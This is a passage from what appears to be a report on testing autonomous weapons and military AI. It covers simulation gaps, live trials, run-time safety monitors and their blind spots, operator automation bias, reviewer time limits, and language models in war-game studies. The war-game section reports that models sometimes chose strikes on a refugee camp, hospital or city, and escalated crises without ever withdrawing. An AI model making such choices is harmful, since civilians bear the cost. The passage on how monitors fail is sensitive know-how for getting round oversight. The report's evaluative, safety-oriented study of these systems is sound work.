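The guidebook calls the mismatch between simulated and real conditions the "reality gap" but does not quantify it. A general figure would be of limited use because the gap depends on the sensor, the software and the task. A simulator may predict a drone's path to within a few metres and still produce thermal images that differ greatly from those the drone's camera records.

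Testers can measure how much performance their own system loses outside the simulator by photographing real vehicles, rebuilding the same scenes in simulation and running the same recognition software on both. If the software finds 95 of 100 guns in the simulated images and 80 in the real ones, its detection rate drops by 15 percentage points. For flight, testers can compare how often the aircraft completes the same manoeuvre in simulated and real wind.

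A small drop in accuracy can still be serious for civilians. If the drone mislabels 1 civilian vehicle in 4,000 in simulation and 1 in 1,000 in reality, its accuracy drops by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it makes four times as many dangerous mistakes and fails a requirement that it seemed to pass comfortably in simulation.

Testers should compare simulated and real results scene by scene, because a simulator can match the overall failure rate and still be inaccurate. A drone might fail in 10 of 100 simulated scenes and in 10 of the 100 matching real ones, but in completely different scenes. The simulation would then give a commander the wrong list of conditions to avoid.

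Software can also fail in simulation but work in the real world. If it learned from real photographs, it may fail on simulated ones because of the way the simulator draws shadows. Before engineers retrain the drone to fix a simulated failure, they should try to reproduce the failure with real images, or they may spend months adapting the drone to a fault in the simulator.

### What simulation can show about lawful use

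Simulation works well for testing the limits on area and time because testers always know exactly where the simulated drone is and when the time limit expires. In a 12-second dive, they can make the limit expire at every tenth of a second, which takes 120 runs, and repeat all the runs under different kinds of jamming. A live trial could cover only a few of these cases. If the runs use the real software, they are strong evidence about its logic, but testers still have to measure navigation errors in flight.

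Simulation can also test the abort logic. It can show whether the drone obeys a command that arrives just as it switches targets, or whether it keeps diving when the video freezes but the radio still seems to work. Hardware-in-the-loop runs can then add the real delays. Together these tests provide good evidence that the drone can stop when the operator tells it to, but not that the operator will notice a reason to stop it.

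Simulation is often the only practical way to test rare combinations of conditions. Dust, low sun, a jammed link and a tracked ambulance are unlikely to occur together on a range by chance. But a drone's ability to recognise the ambulance in those conditions depends on how the ambulance looks, which simulators often reproduce badly. Simulated results are best used to choose which combinations to stage with real vehicles.

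Synthetic images can leave out details that a recogniser relies on, so evidence about distinction and protected emblems should come mainly from real images. A low false-positive rate on simulated vehicles is weak evidence, however many vehicles the testers simulate.

Civilian behaviour is harder still to simulate. For their two-aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues used a model of how pilots fly, based on a large body of radar data. But their simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots more careful, so they judged some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced to be even rarer in reality than it predicted. An army is unlikely to have comparable data on how refugees move around artillery under fire. If a programmer makes every simulated civilian flee from an explosion, the simulation will never include a father who runs towards it to reach his child, however many times the test is repeated.

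An inventive enemy causes problems for both search methods. Adaptive stress testing can use only the disturbances that programmers provide, so it might move a plywood decoy around a field but could not add a red cross to an ammunition lorry unless they had included that option. It also penalises unlikely events, which can mislead testers. If they give a new decoy a probability of 1 in 1,000, the algorithm will tend not to select it, and importance sampling will give the failures it causes little weight. But an enemy who discovers that the decoy works may put one in every field. Testers should therefore remove the penalty for an enemy's choices and report the failure rate separately for each tactic.

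## Running live trials

Simulation cannot fully show how well the artillery drone's camera works on a muddy ambulance or how the aircraft behaves in gusting wind, so at some point the army has to fly it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the standard for operational tests, which should use hardware like the version the forces will receive, trained operators, and realistic conditions and threats. Testers normally work up to that standard in stages, because a drone whose behaviour is still unknown is dangerous to them.

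### Preparing the flights and the range

Before the first flight, testers should use simulation to resolve any problem that could endanger people on the range, especially problems with the drone's boundary, its time limit and its response to an abort command. They should also record their predictions for each flight so that they can check the simulator against the results.

Testers can fly a drone's software on other aircraft before the drone itself flies. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems suggests starting with simulated physics, then moving to a cheap small aircraft, a complex substitute such as a converted fighter, and finally the final aircraft. A foam model plane running the drone's software can crash at little cost. But it shakes and turns differently from the drone, so testers learn more from its flights about the software's logic than about how well the finished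 drone's sensors and steering will work.

Testers can bring in the other participants just as gradually. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) outlines a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly a jet into formation behind another aircraft. The lead aircraft could be a computer model, a ground simulator flown by a pilot, or a real jet. Starting with the first two would let engineers find faults before two real aircraft were close enough to collide.

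The range has to be large enough to contain a drone that stops responding to commands. A drone with 20 minutes of fuel and a speed of 50 metres per second could travel 60 kilometres. Closing that much land is rarely practical, so testers can fit a separate device that cuts the motor when it receives a command over its own radio link, or when it loses that link. The danger area then shrinks to the ground the drone could reach by gliding or falling. Most flights should also carry a dummy warhead.

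Safety limits restrict what a trial can show. Hobbs and colleagues' plan allowed flights only by day, in clear weather and at set heights, with no other traffic nearby except a camera aircraft. These limits are sensible for a first flight, but the results don't show how the drone would behave at night or in mist, so testers have to relax the limits as the drone proves reliable. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the American think tank CNAS, recommends revising test-safety policies because an uncrewed system poses a different risk to life from a crewed one. If nobody is underneath, an army can risk losing a drone in fog to find out why it crashes.

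### Instruments, stand-ins and deception

Every gun, vehicle and dummy needs a recorder that logs its true position. Satellite receivers are the obvious choice, but testers also need radar or cameras on the ground, because a trial that jams the drone's navigation may jam the receivers too. The clocks on all these instruments have to agree.

Testers also need a record of what the software detected, because observers on the ground cannot see why the drone did not attack. If it flies past an ambulance without attacking, it may have recognised the ambulance, or it may not have detected a vehicle. In the second case, it might well attack the next one it detects.

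Old guns with their engines running make good targets, heated dummies can stand in for people near them, and testers can drive an ambulance by remote control. The test equipment must not mark which vehicles are targets. If every target carries the same antenna, or if only the civilian vehicles have no driver, the drone may do well or badly for reasons that won't exist in war. If the drone pulls up 200 metres short to spare the ambulance, the trial leaves out the last four seconds of the dive, when the picture is clearest and an operator might still abort.

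Scripted flights should come before free play, because a script lets testers repeat the same scene and measure what changes. In free play, the opposing team should be free to deceive the drone in any way the safety rules allow, without warning the operators or the developer. If the team adapts after seeing each day's results, testers should score each day separately, because an average over ten days would hide a trick that the team discovered on the ninth.

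### Stopping rules and human control

Testers should write two kinds of stopping rule before the trial. Safety rules end a flight, for example when the ground team loses track of the drone. Other rules set when the whole trial ends. Without them, a programme office could stop when the score happens to look good, and the result would usually overstate how well the system performs.

When a safety officer interrupts a dive, nobody can know whether the drone would have turned away in time, so the report should give the failure rate both with interrupted dives left out and with them counted as failures. Suppose the officer cuts the motor in three of 50 dives because the drone is heading for the ambulance, and the other 47 end without a wrongful strike. The failure rate is zero by the first method and 6 per cent by the second.

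Human control should relax in a fixed order, with a written condition for each move:

1. A person flies the drone while the software records what it would have attacked.
2. The software flies but asks permission before each attack.
3. The software attacks unless the operator cancels.
4. Testers cut the link during dives, and the drone has to break off by itself.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 American test that used the recording method for a collision-avoidance system. The system logged when it would have taken over, while a safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. The method is safe but incomplete, because the software is tested only on the situations that arise along the pilot's route. When the software needs permission to act, testers should count the requests that operators refuse, because a trial with no wrongful strikes is much less reassuring if the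 software requested 20 and the operators refused them.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance puts a simple monitor between the AI and the aircraft's controls. When the monitor detects that the aircraft is about to cross a limit, it switches to a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out the basic design, in which engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the complex controller that normally flies the aircraft. Some fighters already protect their pilots this way, with a system that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up if it predicts a crash into the ground.

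For the artillery drone, the backup could be a level turn away from the boundary. The radius of such a turn is V² / (g × tan φ), where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 50 metres per second and 45 degrees, the radius is about 255 metres. The drone travels another 50 metres in the second it takes to start turning, and we allow 100 metres for navigation error. The monitor therefore has to act at least 405 metres from the boundary, whatever caused the AI to head towards it.

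A sudden switch can spoil a manoeuvre, so some designs blend the two controllers instead. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this rule:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The pilot can be a person or an AI. Roughly, h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have during the backup manoeuvre if it began the manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the backup starts to intervene. If β is 0.01 per metre, the backup supplies about 5 per cent of the command when h is 300 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres, and all of it at zero.

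They tested the method in five flights in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the system completed all 14 test points. In one, it kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to go higher and then lower. In another, the pilot pulled much harder than the 4 g limit, and the measured force exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded with a slight delay. That delay is a reason to set the monitor's limit slightly inside the real one. The system's model also ignored wind, which would matter more for a light drone.

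No AI was flying in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied similar protection to a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

A monitor makes testing easier to justify because engineers can try a new version of the AI without trusting it to stay on the range. They can retrain the AI every week and keep the same monitor. The monitor also helps with fielding, since a lawyer who can't predict what a neural network will do can still examine strong evidence that the drone will stay inside its permitted area. Arkin's ethical governor was based on much the same idea.

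The protection covers only what the monitor can measure. Position and time are suitable, but a monitor that had to tell an ambulance from a gun would need its own recogniser, which would have the same problems as the AI's. If the monitor and the AI rely on the same satellite signal and it is jammed, both will be wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes two drawbacks in the designs themselves: some safety filters flicker between interventions, and blended controllers are hard to certify formally.

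Test reports should also include how often the monitor took over. If the drone stayed inside its box on 100 flights but the monitor had to stop it from leaving on 30 of them, the monitor works but the AI can't reliably keep the drone inside the box by itself.

### The AI-flown X-62A

The best-known live trial of an AI pilot also used the X-62A. DARPA and the US Air Force wanted to find out whether machine-learning software that had already fought in simulation could safely fly a fighter in a dogfight. The jet made 21 test flights in California between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

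In September 2023, an AI-controlled jet flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

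The flights also exposed faults that simulation had missed. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance to the other aircraft, and engineers retrained it with that rule. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

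The AI broke none of the training rules, which an official in DARPA's video said codify airmen's safety and ethical norms. This is some evidence that a learned system can keep to written limits against an unpredictable opponent, but it is fairly weak because the software changed so often that no single version flew all 21 flights. The flights also did not test distinction, because the opponent was always a known F-16.

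Later flights also tested performance. FlightGlobal reported that on 3 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the jet while the AI responded to a simulated threat, and that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes software that moved from a simulation to an F-16 simulator and then to live flight. Engineers fed its behaviour in the air back into the simulation and could test updates within hours.

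### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside its fighters. In July 2026 it announced that one of them, the YFQ-44A, had fired a missile over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert and the target existed only in software, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

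The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the steps that led to the shot. The aircraft first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling. They then checked in simulation that it followed the operator's commands precisely.

That check has some legal value, because a commander can't direct or call off an attack if the aircraft doesn't obey. But the shot didn't test distinction, because a digital target can't be mistaken for an airliner. The Air Force says only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, a general says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". How much the person still decides depends on how narrow those parameters are, and a trial could measure that by changing the scene after the pilot has set them.

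More trials followed in the autumn. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that a pilot in an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) described the first formation flight and practice in long-range air combat, which took place in November. On 2 December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported a missile launch from the programme's other aircraft. These trials of control, formation flying and weapon release concerned performance and safety.

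Emerald Flag, a large exercise, could produce broader evidence. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, calls it a new chance to test how the US Air Force's fighter drones work with crewed aircraft. American rules let testers use data from such exercises. To learn anything about distinction, the organisers would have to include neutral and civilian aircraft and count how often the drones proposed attacking them.

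### Drone boats and breaching robots

The US Navy's trials of autonomous boats went less smoothly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the month before, and that another had struck it, ridden up over its deck and fallen back into the water. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. The captain was rescued. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

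The two accidents show why a test crew should treat a drone as live until someone has physically disconnected its engine, even when it is being towed. Neither produced evidence about targeting, but the collision has some bearing on civilian safety, since a fishing boat with a dead engine would be much the same obstacle.

The US Army's Project Sandhills 2.0 trial at Fort Bragg in August 2026 was closer to an experiment with new equipment. Soldiers tried using uncrewed systems to break through obstacles with less risk to themselves. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) lists autonomous trucks, robots carrying breaching charges, drone swarms and mine detectors. Soldiers planned routes and flew small drones, and they and the manufacturers collected feedback for future designs.

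Those aims concern usefulness and soldiers' safety. The closest thing to a legal safeguard was the requirement that a person authorise an anti-drone turret to fire. That requirement leaves the decision to a person but doesn't show how well people make it. Testers could find out by flying friendly or civilian drones past the turret and counting how often the operator approves the shot. The Army plans to assess a unit equipped with prototype breaching systems in early 2027 and could include such tests then.

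### What a range cannot contain

No responsible army will put real civilians in the path of an untested weapon. Testers can instead remove a drone's warhead and its ability to dive, fly it high over an ordinary road, and record what it would have attacked. This tests the drone on real vans and farmers, with some loss of privacy for the people recorded. But the farmers are not fleeing, and the test cannot show how they would react to a diving drone.

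Live trials also lack the fear of combat. An operator on a range can be tired and hurried, and testers can add noise and time pressure, but everyone knows that no family will die if the operator fails to notice the school bus, and that nobody will shell the operator's position if the drone fails to find the gun. Fear might make people more or less cautious, so testers can't simply correct for its absence.

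The opposing team also has little to lose. A prize for fooling the drone may help, but the team's members will go home safely even if they fail. A real enemy whose gun crews are dying has a reason to spend months studying captured drones, and may be willing to hide guns among ambulances. The guidebook adds that there is no reliable data on how adversaries would behave in future conflicts, partly because they conceal their plans and mislead observers.

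### Testing in an ongoing war

Some people argue that a war such as the one in Ukraine fills this gap. The jamming, mud and fear are real there, and the enemy adapts within weeks. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology organisation, was inviting foreign companies to send weapons for trial at the front. The companies would train Ukrainian soldiers online and receive reports on how the weapons performed.

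Combat tests a drone's resistance to jamming well but its choice of targets poorly. Testers in a trial know what every object on the range is, but nobody has that information at the front, and the wreckage of a target is often behind enemy lines. Suppose an army launches 200 drones, loses contact with 120, records 80 apparent hits and can inspect eight of the sites. It can't calculate a false-positive rate from those records, and it may record a mistaken strike on a farm vehicle as a destroyed gun.

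Trials in combat also face a legal objection. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 requires states to review a weapon while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it. A state can't put off the review until combat has shown what the weapon does. Each launch is an attack, so the duties to verify the target and limit civilian harm apply in full, even if the army regards it as a trial.

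Supporters can reply that every weapon has a first use in combat, and that reviewers can approve a new one for narrow uses, such as attacks on a trench line that civilians left long ago. This seems right, but the evidence reviewers need to set those limits has to come from simulation and the test range. Combat data can then support wider use, or show that even the narrow use was a mistake.

The ethical objection to testing weapons at the front in Ukraine is that people living nearby never agreed to take part in an experiment, and that companies and foreign armies will gain much of the benefit. Ukrainians can answer that they are defending those same people, that people also die when weapons are delayed, and that the alternative may be artillery that does more damage. This answer is persuasive for a weapon that Ukrainian forces need now, but weaker for a foreign prototype whose maker could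 have found the same faults on a test range at home.

The commander can ask whether the attack would go ahead with this weapon if nobody were collecting data. If so, recording the result adds no danger to civilians and may protect others later. If the commander would otherwise have used a better-understood weapon, or not attacked at all, the test exposes civilians to extra risk.

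## Testing decision-support tools together with their operators

Suppose the army changes the artillery drone so that it needs an operator's permission for every attack. Its recognition software then becomes a decision-support system. The original requirement allowed the software to label at most 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000 as a target. If operators refuse nine out of ten of these mistaken requests, the army will attack about 1 civilian vehicle in 20,000. If they approve every request, the figure stays at 1 in 2,000. Tests of the software alone can't show which will happen, so testers have to try the operators and the software together.

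### Designing the experiment

The participants should be the people who will do the job, with the training they will have in war. Testers randomly assign half of them to use the tool, while the rest get the same video, maps and time limit without the software's labels. Testers plant some wrong recommendations, such as one to attack a drilling rig, among the right ones and count how many the operators catch.

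Testers can't tell whether the tool helps unless they compare its operators with a second group working without it. Suppose the trial includes 2,000 civilian vehicles. The tool recommends attacking 40 of them, and its operators refuse 28 of those recommendations and approve 12. If the second group wrongly chooses 20 of the 2,000 vehicles, the tool has reduced the danger to civilians, even though its operators missed 30 per cent of its errors. It has increased the danger if the second group wrongly chooses only 5. Testers also have to count the correct recommendations that operators refuse, because an operator who refuses everything will catch every error.

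Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people missed more errors when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If half the recommendations in a trial are wrong, participants will soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in war. But realistic error rates require a large experiment. If the tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations, 60 operators must each judge 100 scenes to encounter about 60 errors in total.

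The errors should also be ones the tool has actually made. An operator will immediately spot a school bus labelled as a howitzer, but a drilling rig in blowing dust may fool the operator for the same reason it fooled the software. Some scenes should contain an omission, such as a correctly labelled gun with two people behind it whom the software missed.

Participants should use the same screen that the army will field. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to excessive trust even among highly trained users such as pilots. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, operators will probably approve more often. A supplier who later redesigns the screen has changed the system that was tested, even if the recognition software is the same.

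Operators can also make poor decisions because a tool never shows them a better option. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from a commander seeing several plausible targets and giving too much weight to the one the tool recommends. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which the user compares available strike aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel. An operator working through such a list might never consider waiting for the gun to leave the yard. Testers can look for this problem by having officers write down the reasonable options for each scene beforehand. If the group without the tool often decides to wait and the group with it almost never does, the tool may be discouraging a feasible precaution.

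Under US Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. These measures are sensible, but the manual leaves the design of the experiment to the testers. They could assess most of the measures with a satisfaction survey, without planting any errors to see whether users notice them.

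### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is reliable, and it can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

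Some of the best-known evidence of automation bias comes from aviation. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues described in 1992, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 per cent of them complied. In a 2024 UC Merced study, about two-thirds of participants in simulated life-or-death decisions let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random.

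Soldiers may behave differently. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes the design of the nine-country experiment that the public sample came from. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then usually received advice that was randomly right or wrong and was said to come from an AI or a human analyst. They could change their answer afterwards.

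In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

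This is encouraging, but the set-up probably made the task easier than real targeting. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator using a targeting tool often sees its label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. The cadets were volunteers who had not yet served as officers, and the researchers surveyed them in 2025, three years after they surveyed the public.

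The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust, because they counted advice as followed only when someone switched to it. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

In another result relevant to writers of test reports, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to its accuracy. They had no way to know this, and an operator whose commander describes a poorly tested tool as proven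 will have the same problem.

The largest military study suggests that personnel are averse to relying on AI. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI targeting tool and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the tool. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

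The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. It does not show that they examine its recommendations well, because people can trust a machine less than an intelligence officer and still trust both too much. The effect of the extra information is also ambiguous. If explanations raise approval of correct recommendations from 70 to 85 per cent and leave approval of wrong ones at 10 per cent, they help. If approval of wrong recommendations also rises, to 25 per cent, the explanations only make the tool more persuasive. Testers can distinguish these cases only by planting errors that come with plausible explanations.

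### How much time a reviewer has

Even a careful operator needs time. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, CSIS reports, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person approving all 1,000 would have had about 86 seconds for each, without a break. If several people share the work, the time available is:

minutes per target = (reviewers on duty × 1,440) / (targets per day × reviewers needed for each target)

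*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a US Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people that used Maven in exercises. Split into two 12-hour shifts, such a cell would have ten people on duty. The table shows how long they would have for each target if each needed one reviewer and nobody did anything else. The average for the first 29 days comes from the 11,000 targets in the US Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The figure of 5,000 is the number of targets Maven can process a day with language models, according to an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson reported by GZERO Media (2026). The last row uses an Army ambition, also described by Probasco, to make 1,000 decisions in an hour to choose or dismiss a target.

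| Tempo | One person reviews every target | Ten people share the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| About 380 a day (average over 29 days) | 3 minutes 48 seconds | 38 minutes |
| 5,000 a day (reported capacity) | 17 seconds | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour (Army ambition) | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

These figures assume a number of reviewers and don't measure how long anyone took in Iran, where planners had probably studied many of the headquarters and missile sites on the first day's list long before the war. But a reviewer working from an old file still needs time to check whether the building's use has changed, as it had at a school in a former military complex that was reportedly among the first day's targets. Reviewers also have less time for each target than the average, because they spend some of it on recommendations they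 refuse. If they refuse as many as they approve, the time for each is halved. Targets also arrive unevenly. If 200 of the day's 1,000 come in one hour, ten reviewers have three minutes for each instead of 14.

Suppose a reviewer needs 12 minutes per target: one to watch the video, three to compare it with another source, three to look for protected sites and recent signs of civilians, and five to estimate the harm and consider a different weapon. Ten people could just about review 1,000 targets a day this way, but to review 5,000 they would have to skip most of the steps.

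Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement that CSET quotes. That would be true even if each decision took three seconds. Testers can measure how time pressure affects operators' ability to catch wrong recommendations by giving them the same scenes with different time limits. Suppose operators catch 80 per cent of wrong recommendations in ten minutes, 60 per cent in two minutes and 30 per cent in 20 seconds. If the tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 5 per cent are wrong, operators would approve 10, 20 or 35 wrong attacks a day, depending on the time limit. An army with such results could include a maximum number of targets per reviewer per hour in the tool's operating envelope.

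Claims about time saved need the same check. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement. According to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*, the Department of Defense has reported that new AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time does not by itself make the work more accurate. Testers could compare a group using the AI tools with a group using the old method, on the same cases with known errors, to see whether the faster check catches as many.

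Faster targeting may also increase the harm from lawful attacks. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. In their example, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. Their argument is theoretical, and an army might pursue widespread destruction without such tools. Still, the argument gives testers another reason to report expected civilian harm per day of use as well as per attack.

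### Language models in a simulated air war

Large language models, such as Claude or ChatGPT, produce text, unlike vision models that draw boxes around vehicles in images. CSIS reports that language models in Maven can answer an analyst's questions, find patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Testers need to know whether those courses of action are lawful.

Much of the research on this question puts models in charge of fictional countries. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues set up crises among eight countries, all run by the same model in each simulation, and scored how far the countries escalated. All five models they tested escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted their code to study targeting.

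Drinkall's simulations each involved six unnamed countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. One model played all six. On each turn, every country could choose three actions from a menu of 30, half of which were military strikes. Five strikes were on military targets such as an airbase. Five were on "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a bridge or power station. The other five were on a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. After each turn, a separate prompt summarised the results for the next one.

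Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulations each, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and everything else unchanged. The Civilian Target Rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, added up over all six countries. The Dual-use Target Rate is the same average for dual-use targets.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian-target strike | Civilian Target Rate (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use Target Rate |
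|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

The confidence intervals are wide. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed significantly in the Civilian Target Rate, and no models differed significantly in dual-use strikes. Civilian strikes did not vary significantly by region, but Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 chose more dual-use targets in some regions than in the South China Sea.

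These rates come from simulations with up to 252 choices each, since six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns. A player choosing at random would have struck civilian targets about 42 times per simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. This offers little reassurance, because the menu named the targets, and a strike on a labelled refugee camp can't be explained by an unclear image. The dual-use rate is harder to interpret, because a bridge that carries ammunition may be a lawful target and the simulation doesn't provide the facts needed to judge proportionality.

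Drinkall also assigned expected civilian casualties to each civilian or dual-use strike, using the average of three past incidents. A bridge scored 5 and a residential city 221. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which suggests that a test with one question and one answer could miss some of the danger. However, the average per strike can fall even as total harm rises. A simulation with a single strike on a city averages 221. If the model also bombs 20 bridges, total expected casualties rise to 321 but the average falls to about 15. Drinkall separately reports the worst strike in each simulation, which avoids this problem, as would reporting the total.

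Drinkall accepts that the models may have been more aggressive because half the actions on their menu were strikes. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether officers given the same menu would have done better. It gives good evidence that these models sometimes chose plainly unlawful targets when they played national leaders, and weaker evidence about what they would recommend to a real targeting officer. The models are also well behind those available in late 2026.

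### The benchmarks of 2026

A model can answer questions about the rules correctly and still break them. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models on military legal doctrine, including rules of engagement, and counts correct answers. The stronger models, including GPT-4o, scored above 93 per cent in most categories, while weaker models scored between 69 and 84 per cent. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. In Drinkall's simulations, a third of GPT-4o's runs included a strike on a civilian target. The two studies measure different things, and a buyer who saw only the ARMOR score would have a much better opinion of GPT-4o than one who saw both results.

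Newer models have also behaved aggressively in crisis simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They rarely launched a strategic nuclear attack, but the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, yet none ever accommodated the other side or withdrew. These results concern strategy more than the law on attacks, but they are relevant to planning tools because a model that never proposes backing down could leave its user with a poor set of options.

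*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with people, which Drinkall's study could not do. In one simulation about Taiwan, the human participant playing the United States began by sending ships through the Taiwan Strait in a freedom-of-navigation operation. Some models chose the same move, and others chose exercises with allies. Such a comparison can show that a model is more aggressive than the people it advises, but agreement with them doesn't make its advice lawful.

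Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers escalation, proliferation and arms control, cites research on models' sensitivity to irrelevant features of a prompt and their unreliability on multiple-choice tests. Testers can ask about the same case in 20 wordings, with the options in different orders, and report the worst result as well as the average. If waiting is the right answer and a model recommends it in 19 versions but recommends attacking in one, an average score of 95 per cent does not tell a commander that the error was a recommendation to attack.

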